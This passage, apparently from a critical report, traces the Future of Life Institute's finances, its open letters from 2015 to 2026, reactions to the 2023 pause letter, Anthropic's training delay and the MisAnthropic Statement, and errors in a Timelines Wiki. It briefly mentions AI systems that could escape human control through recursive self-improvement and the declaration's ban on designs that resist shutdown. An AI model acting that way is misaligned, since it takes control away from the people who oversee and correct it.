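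Fortune (2021) reported that Shiba Inu's anonymous founder had given Buterin half of the supply, on the theory that the coin would grow as long as Buterin didn't sell. When Buterin donated a tenth of the available coins to Covid relief in India in May 2021, the price fell by 33%. Selling a large holding pushes the price down, so multiplying the number of coins by the latest price overstates what they are worth.

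The accounts allow a rough estimate of what FLI received. It recorded $670.5 million in contributions for 2021, nearly all of which must have come from Buterin, and lost $123.6 million on sales of assets that year, leaving about $547 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* shows a further $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. If those losses were all on Buterin's coins, the gift was worth only about $396 million in the end. If FLI had already sold the coins and bought something else, $547 million is closer to the cash it received.

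Most of the money left FLI's accounts almost at once:

| Year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations, $ million | 13.4 | 372.7 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 26.7 |

The 2022 figure most likely reflects a transfer of much of Buterin's gift to the Lightcone Foundation, rather than a surge in grants to outsiders. Lightcone is a charity set up to support FLI's sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation. Siviq, a database of nonprofits, shows that it took in $163.3 million that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list Lightcone as a related organisation, with Aguirre on its board, and show that it gave FLI $45.2 million, or 99% of FLI's income. Lightcone therefore appears to be returning the money as FLI needs it, which makes FLI's own net assets of $4.3 million at the end of 2025 a poor guide to how much money it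 can call on.

### From fellowships to family groups

In 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants programme with Buterin's money, including fellowships for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential risks from AI. FLI's *Archives* also list grants for research on nuclear war and PhD fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China. Fellowships support a person for several years, which avoids some of the trouble the 2015 grantees had with yearly payments.

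FLI's vetting failed badly in 2022, when the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation connected to *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish newspaper. The Swedish magazine *Expo* revealed the offer in January 2023. FLI explained that it had made the offer before completing its background checks, had withdrawn it in November 2022 because of what they showed, and had paid nothing. Withdrawing the offer before it was exposed counts in FLI's favour, but the paper's politics were publicly known, and FLI should have looked into them before making any offer.

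By 2025 FLI was funding much more than research. Its *2025 Grants* page describes eight institutional grants but doesn't give their amounts. Some supported familiar kinds of work, such as a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy. Others supported a faith-informed initiative in Utah called "Organized Intelligence", a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, and films and other content from HITRECORD. HITRECORD is the company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who later spoke at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly. The page covers only some of the year's grants, so it can't show what share went to research.

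Buterin criticised this turn towards advocacy in March 2026, though the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no role in its decisions. He was right that FLI had changed. In 2015, research grants made up 89% of its spending and outreach 3%. In 2025, it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, which was more than its payroll and about three times the $1.9 million reported in its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

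As he did at New Orleans, Aguirre bases his case for the new strategy on the race between AI companies. More research papers won't stop that race. The companies can pay for technical research themselves, but they have little reason to fund research that might count against their own products. FLI is unusually well placed to fund that research because it accepts no money from AI companies, including Musk's.

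### The wiki's grant entries

The Timelines Wiki has four entries on grants. The January 2015 entry is accurate, except that it lists the funding for the request for proposals as Musk's full $10 million, when only $6 million of that was available through it. The July 2015 entry has the right date and number of projects, but it credits one project to MIT, though no MIT researcher led a project that year. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT won a grant in 2018, so the writer may have mixed up the rounds.

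The entry for September 2021 is the weakest. It lists $5 million in grants for AI alignment, robustness and ethics, but no recipients. According to Intellispect, which summarises tax filings, FLI gave $13.37 million to three organisations that year, including The Future Society, which works on AI policy, and the Improve the News Foundation, Tegmark's news project. One of these payments could be the source of the $5 million figure, but they don't look like a round of alignment research grants. The February 2024 entry has the right title and date for "Realising Aspirational Futures", but it describes a call for applications as if FLI had already allocated the money.

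The wiki omits the 2018 grant round, even though its criteria call for all major grant programmes and it cites FLI's 2018 annual report for the California resolution. It also omits Buterin's gift, the source of nearly all the money FLI has spent since 2021. This second omission follows the criteria, which cover grants FLI makes but not donations it receives.

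## The open letters and what followed them

An open letter costs FLI much less than a conference or a round of grants, and reaches far more people. The method has hardly changed since 2015. A few people write a short text and privately send drafts to well-known figures. FLI then publishes the text with those figures' names at the top, tells the press and opens a web form for everyone else to sign. In 2023, for instance, FLI staff wrote the letter on pausing AI after consulting researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Only the first people to sign have a chance to get a phrase changed.

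The web form is the weak point, because anyone can type in a famous name. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 text against the AI company Anthropic, checks each signature by email. This shows that someone controls the email address, but not that they are the person named on the form.

| Letter | Demand | Addressee | Signatures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | AI researchers | More than 8,000 | Part of the reason a US funder consulted Russell |
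| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Governments | About 30,000 | No treaty in force |
| Letter to the UN, August 2017 | Protection from autonomous weapons | States in the UN's conventional weapons talks | 116 company founders at launch | Talks continued |
| Weapons pledge, July 2018 | No help with lethal autonomous weapons | The signatories themselves | Over 2,400 people and 160 organisations at launch | Voluntary, with no penalties |
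| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause on the largest training runs | AI labs, then governments | More than 30,000 | No general pause |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban until two conditions hold | Nobody named | More than 100,000 | No ban |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Limits on AI under five headings | Lawmakers and AI companies | Hundreds at launch | Basis for FLI's Washington assembly |
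| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 (not an FLI letter) | Rejection of Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" | The public and investors | About 430 by the next evening | Share sale went ahead |

### Research priorities and weapons

The January 2015 letter came out of the first Puerto Rico conference. Its signatories, who included DeepMind's founders, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial as well as capable. Hardly anyone could object to that. The detail was in an attached list of priorities by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which divided the technical work into four problems:

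- Verification means showing that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't do something harmful anyway.
- Security means protecting the system from attackers.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system after it has started to go wrong.

The list also covered economics, law and ethics, including who is liable when a self-driving car crashes.

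The letter's one traceable effect on a public funder was to help prompt the National Science Foundation to consult Russell about its call for proposals. The foundation might well have consulted someone of his standing anyway.

FLI organised the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, organised the 2017 letter, which FLI hosted. In it, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies asked states to find a way to protect people from such weapons. Signatories of FLI's 2018 pledge went further by promising not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed it. In 2025, DeepMind's parent company, Google, removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its own principles. This shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary commitment, though it did not necessarily break DeepMind's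 narrower pledge.

The treaty talks take place in Geneva under the UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the negotiators' mandate ran until the convention's review conference that November. No treaty banning autonomous weapons is in force.

### The pause letter of March 2023

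OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, FLI published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key developers. Governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange the pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

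More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Early versions of the list included people who hadn't signed, because someone had entered names such as Xi Jinping and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly denied signing and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. FLI stopped displaying new names until it had caught up on checking them. The false names make the exact total less meaningful, but they don't undermine the letter, because they were few and the prominent supporters voiced their support publicly.

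The letter warned about losing control of civilisation, but many signatories had more ordinary worries. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, contacted the first hundred signatories to ask why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they reported that relatively few feared an imminent threat to humanity. Many were concerned about the speed of competition between Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and many did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. The study covers only early signatories who were willing to talk, so it may not represent all 30,000. But it is good evidence that not everyone who signed was predicting doom, or even supported the exact demand. Some people signed because the letter was the most visible way to say that AI companies were moving too fast.

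### The objections

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers objected that FLI was distracting people from harm that companies were already doing. The letter cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, but they wanted attention on exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. FLI's defenders could point out that the letter mentions propaganda and job losses, and that audits and regulation would help with present harms too. This only partly answers the objection, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 and weaker systems on the market, along with whatever harm they were doing.

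Other critics thought a pause was unworkable. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything, and Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. FLI suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, but OpenAI had not published that figure for GPT-4, so its rivals couldn't know exactly where the limit was. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, which governments could in principle track, as the letter recommended. But no government had a tracking system in March 2023, and six months was very little time to build one.

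Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He expected a sufficiently intelligent AI with the wrong goals to kill everyone, thought that solving the problem could take decades, and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt that states would enforce by military means if necessary. The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, which FLI wanted to use to agree on rules for what came next. But if Yudkowsky is right about how hard the problem is, those rules would have come far too early to be of much use.

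Musk's signature also made the letter easy to dismiss as an attempt to slow down OpenAI. He had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, earlier the same month, and a pause at the frontier would have given it time to catch up. Most of the other signatories had no such interest, but Musk's name was in the headlines.

### What followed the letter and what it caused

There was no general pause in the next six months. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he did not present this as a response to FLI. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and it later reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on most benchmarks. On the letter's first anniversary, FLI wrote that instead of pausing, companies had made vast investments in training ever larger systems.

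Politicians became much more active on AI. The White House summoned AI executives in May 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November. Biden's order required companies to report very large training runs, which resembles FLI's proposal to track computing power. The letter does not account for all of this. When it appeared, ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject and GPT-4 had just come out. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit.

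FLI's letter had a smaller but better-documented effect in April 2023, when twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act cited it in a call for a world summit on AI. They rejected some of its language as alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. The Timelines Wiki's history of AI safety also dates a rise in calls to pause or stop AI development from the letter. The order of events fits that account but doesn't show how many of those calls would have come anyway.

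In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies also made such a call, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". FLI does not appear to have organised it. A copy of the list (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories, 533 of them from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. 267 people signed anonymously, which protects employees from their managers but makes the total harder for outsiders to check.

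### Anthropic's training delay

The closest thing to the pause FLI wanted came from one company, more than three years after FLI called for it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons for the delay, which were that Anthropic first wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

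This has little in common with FLI's proposal beyond a halt in training a large model. FLI wanted all the leading labs to stop for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. Anthropic stopped alone, for about a quarter of that time, and its models were already far beyond GPT-4. Amodei had not adopted FLI's view either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

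Lifland welcomed the essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough without an international agreement. A six-week delay is very short by comparison. It can still be worthwhile if it keeps someone from stealing the model's weights, but it is much less than the pause FLI asked for.

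Amodei's proposals for legislation are closer to the 2023 letter than the delay is. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September in which Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei now wants testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better AI, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). FLI had asked for independent audits in 2023. There is no evidence that Amodei got the idea from FLI, and many others had proposed audits by then.

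### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI's next big appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, dropped the time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ban would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Again, the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

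The conditional form addresses Yudkowsky's complaint because it sets no date on which everybody may start again. It also leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence eventually, which some people want. But FLI didn't explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how to measure public support. The first condition is also difficult in practice, because researchers might need to experiment on very advanced systems to learn whether superintelligence can be controlled, and a developer and a regulator could disagree about which experiments already count as building it. The statement was about thirty words long, which surely helped it to collect signatures but left lawmakers to settle these questions.

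The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published in March 2026 after the New Orleans conference, is much more specific. It has five headings:

- keeping humans in charge
- avoiding concentrations of power
- protecting the human experience
- preserving human agency and liberty
- holding AI companies responsible for what they do

The first includes the same conditional ban on superintelligence, off-switches for powerful systems, and a ban on designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Other provisions cover children and companies' legal liability. The declaration's backers include the American Federation of Teachers and other unions, religious groups and parents' organisations, as well as Bannon and Rice. It had hundreds of signatures at launch, far fewer than the superintelligence statement, but a large union can also lobby and tell its members how politicians voted. Vitalik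 Buterin, FLI's biggest donor, criticised this kind of advocacy the same month.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published the MisAnthropic Statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised it, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS says only that it "joined" the coalition, but the addresses are better evidence of its role. FLI promoted the statement heavily the same day, and Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and FLI's head of government affairs, Jason Van Beek, all signed it.

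The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quotes a sentence about curbing Anthropic's political influence that is not in the published statement. FLI may have been working from an earlier draft.

The signatories' first charge is that Anthropic is racing to achieve recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, while warning that it could escape human control. FLI added that, according to Anthropic's filing for investors, Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code. Anthropic doesn't deny building what it warns about. Amodei wrote in September that self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all", and the company argues that having a careful developer at the frontier is better than leaving the field to careless ones. Nate Soares, a signatory who posts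 as So8res, replied in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes on such a dangerous project has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its safety promises. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for more capable models, and dropped commitments to pause on its own. In September, after a researcher resigned over safety, Anthropic cited the same policy in its defence and claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as reported in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The November training delay shows that Anthropic will still sometimes slow down alone, but it can now choose when. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle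 amid growing competition in sector*, thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current harm. Gebru and Bender had made a similar complaint about FLI's letter.

The third charge is lobbying for self-serving regulation, and the most recent example is a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the company had written its published proposals up as legislation because policymakers asked it to, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking Congress for what is in it.

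Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson says the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. FLI uses almost the same phrase for its AI Safety Index, but expects public grades to create the race.

Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. They included the founder of PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Both think Anthropic is too powerful but disagree about what it should do instead, and the statement proposes no policy. Nolan reports that Anthropic's value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and later fell towards $1 trillion. No evidence links the fall to the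 statement. The training delay, announced twelve days later, isn't good evidence of an effect either, because Anthropic had already postponed a run due to start that month and gave other reasons.

### Errors in the wiki's letter entries

The Timelines Wiki has an entry for June 2017 in which FLI co-signs a letter to the UN calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The letter was published on 21 August, the day the UN talks it addressed had been due to begin. Its signatories were company founders, who asked for protection from the weapons but did not explicitly call for a ban. The wiki's reference is titled "Open Letter on Autonomous Weapons", which seems to fit the July 2015 letter better, so the writer may have merged the two. Neither the 2015 letter nor the 2018 pledge has its own entry, although the wiki's inclusion criteria cover notable open letters and advocacy on autonomous weapons.

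The May 2022 entry describes an FLI letter urging a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, with "widespread support" from researchers. It gives no title, addressee or signatory, and no known FLI letter matches it. The entry is probably a mistake, since a widely supported open letter should be easy to find.

The wiki dates the pause letter to 29 March 2023, when newspapers covered it, but FLI dates it to 22 March. The wiki's later entries match FLI's date, placing the end of the six months on 22 September and the anniversary on 22 March 2024. The anniversary entry describes a "comprehensive report" on greater awareness and progress in governance, but omits FLI's admission that the companies had not paused.
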